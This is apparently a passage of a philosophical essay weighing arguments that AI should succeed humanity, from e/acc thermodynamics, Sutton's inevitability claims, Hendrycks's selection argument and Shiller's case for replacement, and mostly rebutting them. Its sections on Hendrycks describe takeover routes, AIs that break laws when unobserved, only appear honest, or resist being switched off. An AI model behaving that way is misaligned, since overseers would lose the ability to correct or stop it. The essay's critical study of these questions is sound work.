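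Later work gives the wider hypothesis some support, mostly in simple models. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) tested the idea on a quantum system with three energy levels. The system favoured the state with a history of absorbing the most work and then releasing the most heat. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) reported a more mixed result from a simulation of particles that have their own source of energy. Without any bias, the particles assembled by one route into stripes with high dissipation and by another into groups of three with low dissipation. Researchers had to bias the simulation to get only one of these structures.

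Natural selection can also reward living things for wasting less energy. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) reviews design principles for the tiny protein machines inside cells, including principles for both using dissipation and avoiding it, on the grounds that selection should favour machines that perform well. Dissipative adaptation is a serious hypothesis about how some driven systems organise themselves, but nobody has shown that it is a law governing life, let alone civilisations.

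### Trees, planets and black holes

In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong forum contributor accepts England's mathematics but doubts that it can predict much about large systems. A tree, for example, turns some of the sunlight it absorbs into sugar and later burns the sugar, so nearly all the energy ends up as heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight heats the bare soil instead. The total dissipation is about the same either way, so it can't explain why the tree is there.

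This may be slightly overstated, since a dark forest absorbs sunlight that pale sand would reflect. But a coat of black paint would do the same, so absorbing more sunlight is not a sign of a greater civilisation.

Planets raise the same problem. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the sun, so it absorbs and re-emits roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. The two planets differ in chemistry, temperature and other details that the size and access terms would have to include. To calculate those terms for a planet, a scientist would first have to study its possible biochemistry, and the equation would then add very little.

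Step 4 extends the argument to the whole universe, where the theory doesn't apply. England's results for driven systems need an outside source of work, like the sun for the Earth. The universe has no known outside source, and as a whole it is using up its free energy.

Building a civilisation would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the goal. Black holes contain far more entropy than all the stars. The contributor calculates that dropping a given mass of bacterial food into any realistic black hole left by a star would create more entropy than growing bacteria on that food ever could. Anyone who judged futures by their entropy should therefore want to throw the Earth into a black hole.

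Verdon would presumably answer that he wants flourishing civilisations, not black holes. But the founders get from black holes to flourishing civilisations only by changing a word. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* first describes matter as capturing free energy and converting it to *entropy*. Later, in discussing the "will of the universe", it describes civilisations as converting free energy to *utility*. Physicists can calculate entropy, but utility is what makes an outcome useful or good for somebody, and England's equations have no term for it.

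### Intelligence and speed

They have no term for intelligence either. The founders reasonably describe intelligence as a faster form of adaptation that helps living things find resources. But a smarter system may dissipate more energy or less, and Extropic's own chips are meant to save it. Verdon could reply that cheaper computing would lead people to do much more of it, so total energy use might well rise. But that is a prediction about customers, and he would need economics to defend it. England himself avoids words such as "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016).

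England's inequality also gives no reason for civilisation to speed up. The minimum entropy produced per copy depends on the ratio of the copying rate g to the decay rate δ, while a population's net growth depends on the difference between them. If both rates doubled, the population would grow twice as fast, but the minimum entropy per copy would stay the same. England points out that growth could in principle become as fast as you like without raising that minimum.

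The founders appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, so the average is 2. In the next generation, three-quarters of the bacteria belong to the faster type, and the average rises to 2.5. If the two halves had left 1.9 and 2.1 descendants, the average would have risen only to 2.005. The founders conclude that free markets, which try many things at once, will adapt faster than a society whose regulators suppress variety.

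This is a fair argument for letting companies experiment, but in the example the average rises only because the less fit lose their share of the population. A society can accept that when the losers are failed companies and other companies can take over their work. The argument doesn't support an experiment that might kill everyone, because no one would survive to learn from the mistake. The theorem also treats fitness as success in reproducing, so it describes viruses that spread faster each year just as well as technologies that improve people's lives.

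### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all these objections fail and the universe does favour bigger and smarter civilisations, step 5 doesn't follow. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the change. To derive a duty from the founders' physics, we would need an extra premise, such as "people ought to promote whatever the universe favours".

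A commenter under the founders' notes shows what is wrong with that premise. Suppose your mother has cancer. Her doctor could treat it but says that would be wrong, because it is the "will of the universe" for the cancer to consume her and return the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body to the ecosystem. His explanation of the science of decay may be accurate, but it gives him no reason to let her die. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* includes a similar example from history. A large share of infants used to die of natural causes, and people didn't conclude that they should let this happen.

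A defender of e/acc could reply that the doctor has misunderstood, since the aim is to expand life and intelligence, and the cancer destroys them. This reply makes the view more attractive, but it abandons the premise that we should follow nature. If we should help the tendencies that expand life and fight the ones that destroy it, the reason is that life is valuable. We then have to decide, without help from thermodynamics, which kinds of life are valuable and whether a world of machines would have enough of that value to justify the loss of humanity.

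The founders also describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", but a faith doesn't create a duty for people who don't share it.

### Verdon's answers

One reply in the founders' notes to people who want to slow AI down is that resistance is futile. The founders write that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" and that steering a system as chaotic as civilisation from above is "practically impossible".

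This is partly true, since planners often fail to predict how an economy will respond to them. But stopping one thing can be much easier than steering everything. Governments took lead out of petrol without having to model civilisation as a whole. The founders also complain that over-regulation slows progress, so they evidently think resistance works, at least for a time. They claim that a society which suppresses change will eventually lose to one that adapts. That may be right, but it depends on competition between societies rather than on thermodynamics.

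The LessWrong contributor points out that someone thrown from an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people have a choice about acceleration, the founders still have to explain why people shouldn't resist it.

Another answer is that holding humanity in its current state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure" and would sacrifice huge benefits. This is a much better kind of reason, because it appeals to what would happen to us and doesn't depend on England's work. But few of those who want to slow AI down are asking for a permanent standstill. Someone who wants ten more years of safety research before anyone builds superintelligence can agree that a permanent standstill would be dangerous and would sacrifice a great deal.

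The founders also address the fear that advanced machines might spread through the universe without feeling anything. They write that there is "no need to worry" about such "zombie" intelligences, because they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. If they are wrong, following the will of the universe could lead to a future full of activity with nobody to enjoy it.

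They offer almost no support for it. Elsewhere in their notes they suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but they give no mechanism or evidence. If consciousness helped a machine get energy, competition might favour conscious machines. If it used energy without improving the machine's behaviour, competition would favour machines without it. England's work doesn't show which is the case, and *E. coli*, his main example of an excellent replicator, probably has no experiences. Even if machines can be conscious and the conscious ones outcompeted the rest, they could be miserable, and a miserable civilisation can capture as much free energy as a happy one.

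## The argument from evolution

People who call AI the next step in evolution usually mean that intelligence has been growing on Earth for billions of years, that machines will soon have more of it than we do, and that we should welcome this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made this argument most explicitly, and he doesn't rely on Verdon's claims about thermodynamics.

### Sutton's four steps

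The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, asked him to explain his view of succession. Sutton gave four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
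4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He said these four steps together make succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable. Patel agreed with all four, and they spent the rest of the interview discussing how people should feel about that succession.

Sutton thinks they should feel proud. He asked listeners to take the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. He counts this last step as one of four great stages. Until now, he said, the most interesting things have been replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how a brain thinks. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it in more ways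 and at different speeds, and AIs might one day design other AIs with no copying at all.

The story of the four stages doesn't support replacing living things with designed minds, though. Stars didn't disappear when planets formed, and life still depends on both. If designed minds followed the same pattern, they would exist alongside life.

Sutton's own research also blurs the contrast between replication and design. In a lecture covered by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he described seeking an AI mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience. Researchers would design how such a mind learns but, much like parents, wouldn't choose most of what it came to know or want. Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them. Sutton warned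 Patel that an AI that absorbs knowledge from its copies might also take in viruses or hidden goals.

### Whether states can limit a technology

Sutton is right that nobody governs the world. But his conclusion depends on the stronger claim that nobody can hold back a technology without governing the world, and there are counterexamples. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, lists treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and says that enforcing the rules against nuclear proliferation has stopped several countries from building a bomb. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments nearly ended production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles even though they disagreed about almost everything else.

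These successes were partial, and some were easier than limiting AI would be. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Governments would also be more tempted by superintelligence than by germ weapons, because it could bring wealth as well as military power. But training the most capable AI systems takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, although methods that need less computing power could change that.

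Hendrycks gives an example of why rivals find it hard to hold back. In it, military leaders think that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but they are sure to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may well take the risk, and so may the enemy. But if each side could check that the other was holding back, refusing would no longer mean defeat. The two governments would need inspectors and a shared fear of losing control, but not a common view of how to run the world.

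### How researchers might reach superintelligence

The least controversial step is the claim that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, because it would hold even if they took centuries. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a university report of a lecture in Singapore, Sutton expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will come to look like a "momentary fixation". People who expect those models to soon lead to superintelligence disagree with him about the date and the method, but they can accept his conclusion.

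Engineers may not need to understand intelligence to build a system that surpasses us. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and a company might train such a system with only a rough idea of how it works. The prediction is more robust if it doesn't depend on that understanding, but succession becomes less attractive. Patel told Sutton that many people worry about entities "we don't fully understand" gaining so much power so fast.

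Going beyond human level would be a choice, so whether researchers do it depends on whether anyone can make them stop. The argument also needs all four steps to be true. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 66 percent sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That forecast would be alarming, but it falls well short of showing that the outcome is inevitable.

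### Whether intelligence brings power

Hendrycks agrees with Sutton that greater intelligence tends to bring control. He notes that tigers and gorillas are stronger than we are, yet their survival depends entirely on us. He estimates that computer hardware runs at least a million times as fast as human neurons. At that speed, an AI as capable as a person could do 11 days of human thinking in one second, which would make it a formidable opponent in a negotiation.

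But thinking is only part of getting things done. Sutton told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The other parts include money, materials, allies and legal rights. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a biologist would still have to wait for the cells in its experiment to grow.

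Humans didn't gain power through individual cleverness alone. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter can't work out from scratch how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, and has to learn from elders a method that was improved over many generations. Sutton agreed, though he considers learning from others a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. If Henrich is right, raw intelligence brings much less power without accumulated culture. This is only slightly reassuring about AI, because an AI can read most of what people have written down.

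Hendrycks describes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which weaker people band together to stop a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks hopes that groups of AIs, with human help, could restrain a dangerous AI in the same way, but he admits that this would fail if one AI were more powerful than all the rest combined.

Hendrycks's account of how machines might take over also depends heavily on human decisions. Companies give AI agents bank accounts, control over other agents and the power to hire and fire, because competitors that do so are pulling ahead. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) describes Sutton's fourth step as a "natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents". In Hendrycks's scenario, managers hand over much of that power, and a law could forbid them to. The tendency is real, and competition would strengthen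 it, but it isn't inevitable.

Even if all four steps hold, the successors could be augmented humans. Sutton repeated this in the interview and added "AI-enabled" people as another possibility. A techno-optimist could therefore accept nearly everything he said. Turing Post quotes him elsewhere as expecting "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs" to succeed us, but the four steps don't show that AIs must follow enhanced humans or succeed us at all.

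Augmentation could also leave many people behind. At drinks after Daniel Faggella's New York symposium, a biologist who wanted humans to merge with AI told Vox's reporter that only a select group would reach the next evolutionary stage.

### Intelligence as a right to rule

Sutton sometimes moves quickly from the idea that AI could gain power to the idea that it would deserve it, though these are different claims. According to David A. Price's essay, reproduced by Slashdot, Sutton asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter and can gain that power.

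Almost nobody thinks that people who score badly on intelligence tests should accept being displaced by those who score well. A brilliant investor may get richer than her neighbours, but she has no right to take their houses, and they have no duty to move out. If intelligence alone gave a superintelligence the right to rule humans, it would also give smarter people the right to rule everyone else.

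A successionist could reply that humans differ too little for the principle to apply, whereas a superintelligence might exceed us by as much as we exceed gorillas. But our treatment of gorillas is a poor precedent. We destroyed much of their habitat because we could, and many people now think that was wrong. A wider gap makes a takeover easier, but it doesn't give the weaker side a reason to accept one. To justify a takeover, a successionist would need to argue that the machine's life is worth more, which is a claim about value, not intelligence.

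### Why inevitability doesn't create a duty

Even if Sutton's prediction is correct, it doesn't give anyone a duty to build a successor. If succession will happen anyway, it doesn't need anyone's help. If it does need help, people can refuse, so it isn't inevitable. Accelerationists therefore can't consistently tell critics that resistance is pointless while telling engineers that succession depends on their work.

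Yet Sutton does move from predicting what will happen to saying what people should do. In his Shanghai speech he presented the four steps as tenets of realistic forecasting and then said, "We should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure." Truthdig quotes an earlier version in which AIs might "displace us from existence" but "we should not resist". That is the closest he comes to claiming a duty, and it is only a duty not to interfere. None of the four steps is a claim about what people should do. Even if an outcome is inevitable, people can have good reason to delay it or limit the harm, as engineers do when they inspect bridges that will eventually fall.

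Timing matters for superintelligence too. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody builds a system that takes over, the chance that it happens within a century is about 87 percent. If treaties cut the yearly chance to 0.5 percent, the chance within a century falls to about 39 percent. Both figures approach certainty over enough centuries, so a forecaster could call succession "inevitable" in either case, but with the treaties, several generations would be much more likely to live out their lives first.

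Sutton campaigns against central control of AI, which suggests that he thinks such control is possible and that people can affect whether it happens. In Singapore he said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and that "we just have to resist" them. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a similar speech in Edmonton, where he argued for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. The research institute he co-founded gives its results away so that no country can dominate them, which also makes it harder for anyone to limit their use.

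He has a serious reason for this, because he fears that authorities with enough power to control AI would abuse that power, as many have in the past. But then the dispute is over whether that danger is worse than the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence, and declaring one outcome inevitable doesn't settle it.

A successionist could accept that superintelligence is inevitable and still say that we have a duty to influence what kind arrives. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, a more careful position than he took in Singapore, where he called AI's development an "unalloyed good". The duty to produce a good outcome is easy to accept, but it gives us no special reason to hurry, and if more time would improve the outcome, it is a reason to slow down.

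### AIs as children

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers who should horrify us. An AI company researcher at the New York gathering made a similar point to Vox. He said that because AIs learned from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on even if humans didn't, so he was okay with that outcome "on the cosmic level."

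The comparison is partly true, because AI systems inherit our language and much of our knowledge. But Patel replied that calling them part of humanity wouldn't settle whether to trust them. The Nazis were human too, and we would hesitate to hand power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis.

Sutton answered that most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. A Russian fed up with the tsar would have been wise to ask what would replace him.

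Patel then made better use of the comparison, saying that good parents don't plan for their son to be president but do try to give him sound values in case he ends up with power. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said we teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what true morality is.

Sutton is less keen on shaping AI's values. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he challenged the prevailing view that an AI's goals should always match ours. In Singapore he proposed changing AIs' environment instead, so that they see cooperation as natural. Parents shape both their children's values and their environment, by punishing lying and choosing a decent school. Society still needs laws and police to stop those children from hurting people once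 they grow up.

Cooperation may also depend on having something to offer. Hendrycks argues that a selfish agent helps others when it expects something in return, and that once AIs are far more capable than any human, they would gain little from working with us. This is why we cooperate with other people much more than with ravens.

The love between parents and children has a biological basis that AIs lack. Under a rule worked out by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative when

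r × B > C

where r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success. Full siblings have an r of one-half, so selection favours helping a brother if he gains more than twice what it costs. Humans and AIs share no genes, so r is zero and no benefit to us is large enough. Hendrycks garbles the rule when he states it, but he draws the right conclusion, that this kind of selection wouldn't make AIs care about us. He adds that we are far more closely related to cows, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat them. Engineers might still build a machine that cares about people. They would have to do it on purpose, though, and couldn't count on family feeling.

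Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that people should seek change that is "voluntary rather than imposed". This is the most attractive part of his position, but also the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If the most intelligent things inevitably gain resources and power, people who would rather keep a human-run world will lose it whatever they choose. Sutton may mean only that nobody should have to accept a brain implant or work for an AI. But people who refuse could still be harmed by what others choose, just as a farmer who declines to buy a tractor can lose his farm to neighbours who own one.

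Sutton also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must evolve the way you want. He meant this as a warning to people who want to control AI, but it applies just as well to a company that builds a superintelligence without asking anyone else. The change would stay voluntary only if somebody had the power to stop such a company, and Sutton distrusts anyone with that much power.

### Hendrycks and the case for resisting selection

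Hendrycks also expects AIs to become fitter than humans, but he concludes that we should resist the process. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- *Variation*: individuals differ.
- *Retention*: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these requires genes or even copying. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Engineers designed them all, but users abandoned Internet Explorer while Google Chrome spread, and Microsoft's replacement browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. So Sutton's age of design wouldn't end selection, because designed things also compete.

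Hendrycks thinks competition among AIs will favour selfish ones. For example, companies might run equal numbers of two kinds of agent, one that never breaks the law and one that breaks it when it expects to get away with it. If the second kind earns its owners more money and gains 10 percent on the first each month, it will outnumber the first by almost ten to one after two years. The 10 percent figure is invented, but the example shows how a small advantage can outweigh the good intentions of many developers. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

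But his definition of "selfish" is very broad. He counts any behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it, and says that a system which takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. By that standard, some harmless software is selfish. People also do much of the selecting. Dog breeders produced animals that are friendlier than wolves, and if courts punished companies heavily enough for their AI agents' crimes, honest agents would spread faster. Hendrycks replies that AIs may only *appear* useful and honest, and that rivalry between companies and countries could overwhelm people's efforts to choose carefully. He calls his scenario speculative. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument but draws heavily on his paper, so it isn't independent support.

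Hendrycks recommends more safety research, and international cooperation to remove the pressure to compete. Such cooperation would weaken the starting premise of Sutton's argument. Hendrycks would also withhold rights from AIs for several decades and avoid building ones that can suffer.

### Why biologists don't see evolution as progress

Hendrycks thinks many people who welcome an AI takeover confuse evolution with progress and goodness. He quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading AI scientist, who says it is "okay" that humans won't remain the crown of creation, because they belong to a grander scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity.

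Since fitness is only reproductive success in a particular environment, organisms can become fitter by losing abilities. Cave fish lost their eyes because they had no use for them in the dark, and tapeworms lost their guts. Natural selection can't plan ahead, and its results need not be good. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate that Hendrycks cites, this accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. The lions that do this leave more offspring, but the species doesn't benefit.

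Evolution is also a branching tree, so it has no single line along which there could be a "next step". Today's bacteria have been evolving for as long as our own ancestors have. The most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but even a strong trend of this kind could exist without a goal. Life began about as simple as it could be, so some of its descendants were likely to become more complex even if change had no preferred direction. Biologists still debate how strong such trends are and what causes them.

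Unchecked selection might also be bad for the AI successors themselves. Hendrycks points out that evolutionary arms races, such as those that produced claws, shells and toxins, cause suffering and waste resources, and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. A population of generous agents is also unstable, because selfish agents can exploit the generous ones and spread. If the same happened among AIs, they could end up in perpetual conflict. Even someone who cared only about the AIs would therefore have a reason to restrain selection.

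## The argument that a better mind should inherit the future

A successor could be cleverer than humans, and better at surviving, without being worth more. To show that it would be worth more, successionists have to argue from moral value, and this is the best argument they have:

1. The experiences and achievements in a future make it good, and it doesn't matter which species has them.
2. Machines could have far more of both than humans ever will.
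3. We ought to bring about the future with the greatest sum of what is good.
4. So we ought to build such machines, even if they take our place.

This argument starts from a moral premise, so Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is" doesn't apply. Step 1 will appeal to anyone who thinks a kind and thoughtful alien would matter as much as a person. Step 2 is a forecast, and most of the philosophical dispute is about what would follow if it came true. Step 3 relies on the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever or whatever enjoys it.

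### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) put the idea into academic form. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, and to leave out most of our faults. Evolution shaped us for survival rather than happiness. We age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly, and a designer wouldn't need to copy any of that.

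He relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, without committing himself to the total view. Under this principle, we should make later generations much better off whenever that takes only a relatively small sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist.

The last clause is there because of a puzzle philosophers call the non-identity problem. If a government bans coal, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. After a few generations, the population will consist of people who would never have been born without the ban. If the government allows coal instead, the people who suffer from the heat can't say that a ban would have made them better off, because they wouldn't have existed. Most of us still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that our duty to the future must concern how well off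 its inhabitants will be, whoever they are, and can't be a duty to particular people. If it is wrong to choose a lower level of well-being over a higher one, he sees no good way to deny that we have similar reasons to choose the higher. He adds that most big policies do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

From this he concludes that once we can design creatures that live much better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He has in mind a gradual extinction in which each generation could be smaller than the last, nobody would be forced or killed, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

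Shiller also says that he neither affirms nor denies a moral obligation to replace ourselves. A right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have ordinary children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, and he allows that sceptics may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

He is at his best when answering objections. He answers the objection that imperfection gives life its depth by saying that designers could include whatever imperfections improve a life, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by chance. He rejects the suggestion that we cure our own faults instead, because starting from scratch would probably be easier and even perfected humans would need a great deal of farmland. If humans add valuable diversity, he says, artificial creatures could vary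 much more, and we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. He adds in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth as that we should replace humans, since wild animals suffer so much.

Shiller's principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, and he may underestimate the sacrifice. People write books, plant trees and found universities partly for those who will come after them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That supports Shiller's claim that the last generation needn't despair, but people could have artificial descendants without giving up humankind.

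### A worked example

Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans or 100 billion machine minds, because a machine needs a tenth of the resources. Each life gets a score, where 0 is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Eight billion people are alive when humanity decides whether machines will replace it. They live out their lives either way, but replacement lowers their scores by an average of 5 points, because some wanted grandchildren and others grieve for human culture. All the numbers are invented, and the example covers only one later generation.

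| | Human future | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Later population | 10 billion humans | 100 billion machines |
| Average well-being | 50 | 80 |
| Sum for the later population | 500 billion | 8,000 billion |
| Change for the 8 billion alive now | 0 | −40 billion |

On the total view, replacement scores 7,960 billion against 500 billion, so it is nearly 16 times as good. What people alive today would lose hardly affects the result.

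The person-affecting view gives the opposite answer. It counts only what is better or worse for people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Our choice determines whether the machines or the 10 billion later humans will exist, so neither group counts. Replacement is therefore worse, because people alive now lose 40 billion points.

Anyone who accepts the person-affecting view can therefore reject a duty to create machines for the machines' own sake. But the view doesn't support humanity's long-term survival either. If the machines nursed and entertained the last generation so well that each person *gained* 5 points, replacement would be better on this view, and the absence of later humans would not count against it. The view also has trouble with the coal example, since the people who suffer from the heat would not have existed without the coal.

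Many people hold a position between the two, thinking it wrong to create someone who will be miserable but not obligatory to create someone who will be happy. On this view, a couple wrongs nobody by choosing not to have a child who would have been happy. Shiller finds such asymmetries hard to justify, and philosophers have struggled to explain them, but denying this one would imply that couples who choose to remain childless have failed in some duty. If couples have no duty to create happy children, there must be some further reason for humanity to have a duty to create happy machines.

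The total view could also require replacing the happy machines. Suppose engineers later find a way to run 10 trillion very simple minds on the same resources, each with a life that scores only 1. The sum is now 10,000 billion, so the happy machines ought to be replaced by barely contented ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers accept it. A successionist who doesn't must say what matters besides the sum, and opponents can then ask whether the survival of humanity is one of those things.

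Even if the total view is right about which outcome is best, it doesn't follow that we must bring it about. The world might be better if you gave away nearly everything you own, but few people think you are obliged to. Step 3 depends on the much more demanding rule that we must always do whatever produces the most good. Without that rule, the argument doesn't establish a duty, though replacement might still be desirable.

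### Claims that a larger sum doesn't cancel

A couple with one gloomy child might work out that if they stopped feeding him, they could afford to raise three cheerful ones. Total well-being would rise, but they would still be monsters. The boy has a claim on them that the possible children don't, and the size of the gain doesn't cancel it.

People alive when superintelligence arrives would have claims of the same kind. Killing them, starving them or taking away their say in how they live would wrong them, even if the resources went to better minds. This would be true even if digital minds mattered morally, just as a country can recognise the full moral worth of immigrants without acquiring a reason to expel its citizens. These claims defeat any duty to replace humanity by force. Shiller agrees that force is wrong, but on the total view the only reasons against it are practical, such as the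 fear and disorder it would cause. A successionist who wants a firm rule against force therefore has to accept rights in addition to the total view.

Appealing to people's moral claims is a weaker objection to replacing humanity if the replacement is gradual and voluntary. Humans who are never born have no claims, and if everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody's rights would be violated.

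But voluntary extinction would require everyone to choose not to have children. If 99 percent of people stopped having children and the remaining 80 million grew by a fifth each generation, the population would return to 8 billion after about 25 generations. Some religious communities already grow faster than that. A voluntary programme would therefore probably leave plenty of humans, and completing it would mean preventing the holdouts from having children. Shiller's conditions allow humanity to shrink, but they make our extinction very hard to engineer.

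### Faggella's worthy successor

Wired reported that Daniel Faggella, speaking at his San Francisco symposium, said a worthy successor would need consciousness and "autopoiesis", the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. He doesn't judge a successor by total happiness, but wants to see growth in what he calls "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things act and persist. He dismisses the hope of keeping humans in charge for good as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

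The consciousness requirement is the most important part of his argument, because a machine that felt nothing could be enormously powerful and still be no good to anybody, including itself. The requirement also helps explain why he opposes the race between AI companies. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and companies racing each other have little reason to wait for one. He therefore sees a duty to build a worthy successor, and not to build any successor until we know how to make a worthy one.

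He hasn't settled what "worthy" means either. According to The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, he asks guests on his podcast how we should define such a being as well as how to create it. The guest in that episode, former OpenAI interim chief executive Emmett Shear, imagines AGI as a kind of living system. The title compares AGI to a new type of cell, which can join a body without replacing the others.

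In a 2026 exchange on a rationalist forum, a critic complained that people looking for one ultimate value keep choosing scientific terms that give absurd results when taken to the extreme. If complexity is the goal, random noise may score highest, and if entropy is the goal, the best universe is a thin cloud of gas. The critic suspected that Faggella had avoided this problem only by choosing a vaguer word. A sympathetic commenter answered that Faggella is really asking what kind of process should shape the future, which needn't presuppose that AIs will replace us. That reading makes his view much easier to accept, but it is hardly successionism any more. On the harsher reading, he asks people to give up things they know are valuable, such as love and friendship, for something nobody can yet describe, and until somebody can describe it, his argument could support at most a duty to do research.

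### Sharing the future with machines

In the worked example, the total view favours fewer and fewer humans until there are none, though even a believer in that view might prefer to keep some. Suppose people reserve a tenth of the Earth's resources for 1 billion humans and leave the rest to 90 billion machines. Excluding people alive today, the sum is 50 + 7,200 = 7,250 billion, which is 750 billion less than under full replacement.

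The result changes if the machines might not be conscious. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they talk as if they were happy but feel nothing. Full replacement is then worth 0.8 × 8,000 = 6,400 billion on average, because if the machines feel nothing, nobody is left to notice. If the surviving humans could always find the mistake and build conscious machines instead, coexistence would still be worth 7,250 billion. Even if they succeeded only half the time, it would be worth about 6,530 billion. If they always succeeded, coexistence would be worth more than replacement whenever the chance that the machines feel nothing is above roughly 9 percent.

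Moravec and de Garis both expected the machines to leave for space. If machines could use a million times the resources of the Earth, they would give up about a millionth of the total by leaving the planet to humans. A very small chance that humans would prove useful could make up for that loss.

Humans might also do harm by staying, such as by starting a war with the machines or mistreating them for centuries, and a successionist could assign that harm a large negative value. The argument for coexistence therefore makes the duty depend on estimates that nobody can make with confidence. It doesn't defeat the duty by itself, but it gives a cautious successionist a reason to put off any step that humans couldn't reverse.

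### Whether putting humans first is a prejudice

Successionists often treat a preference for humanity as a bias that a fair-minded person would overcome, as Page reportedly did when he called Musk a speciesist. The word comes from the campaign for animals. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Richard Ryder used it in a leaflet, and the philosopher Peter Singer took it from him and made it central to *Animal Liberation* in 1975. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer restates his view that we ignore or discount the interests of sentient animals merely because they aren't human, and that this is parallel to racism and sexism in important respects. He argues instead for equal consideration of interests, which means that a pig's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a person.

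Under the principle of equal consideration, if an AI could suffer, its makers couldn't ignore its suffering just because it runs on silicon. But the principle also protects people, since their interest in staying alive counts for as much as anybody's.

The principle concerns beings that have interests, and an unbuilt machine has none. Mistreating a conscious AI because of what it is made of may be speciesist, but declining to create one doesn't discount anyone's interests. To argue from the charge of speciesism to a duty to build a successor, a successionist has to bring back the total view or something like Shiller's principle, along with their difficulties.

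### Williams, Singer and the point of view of the universe

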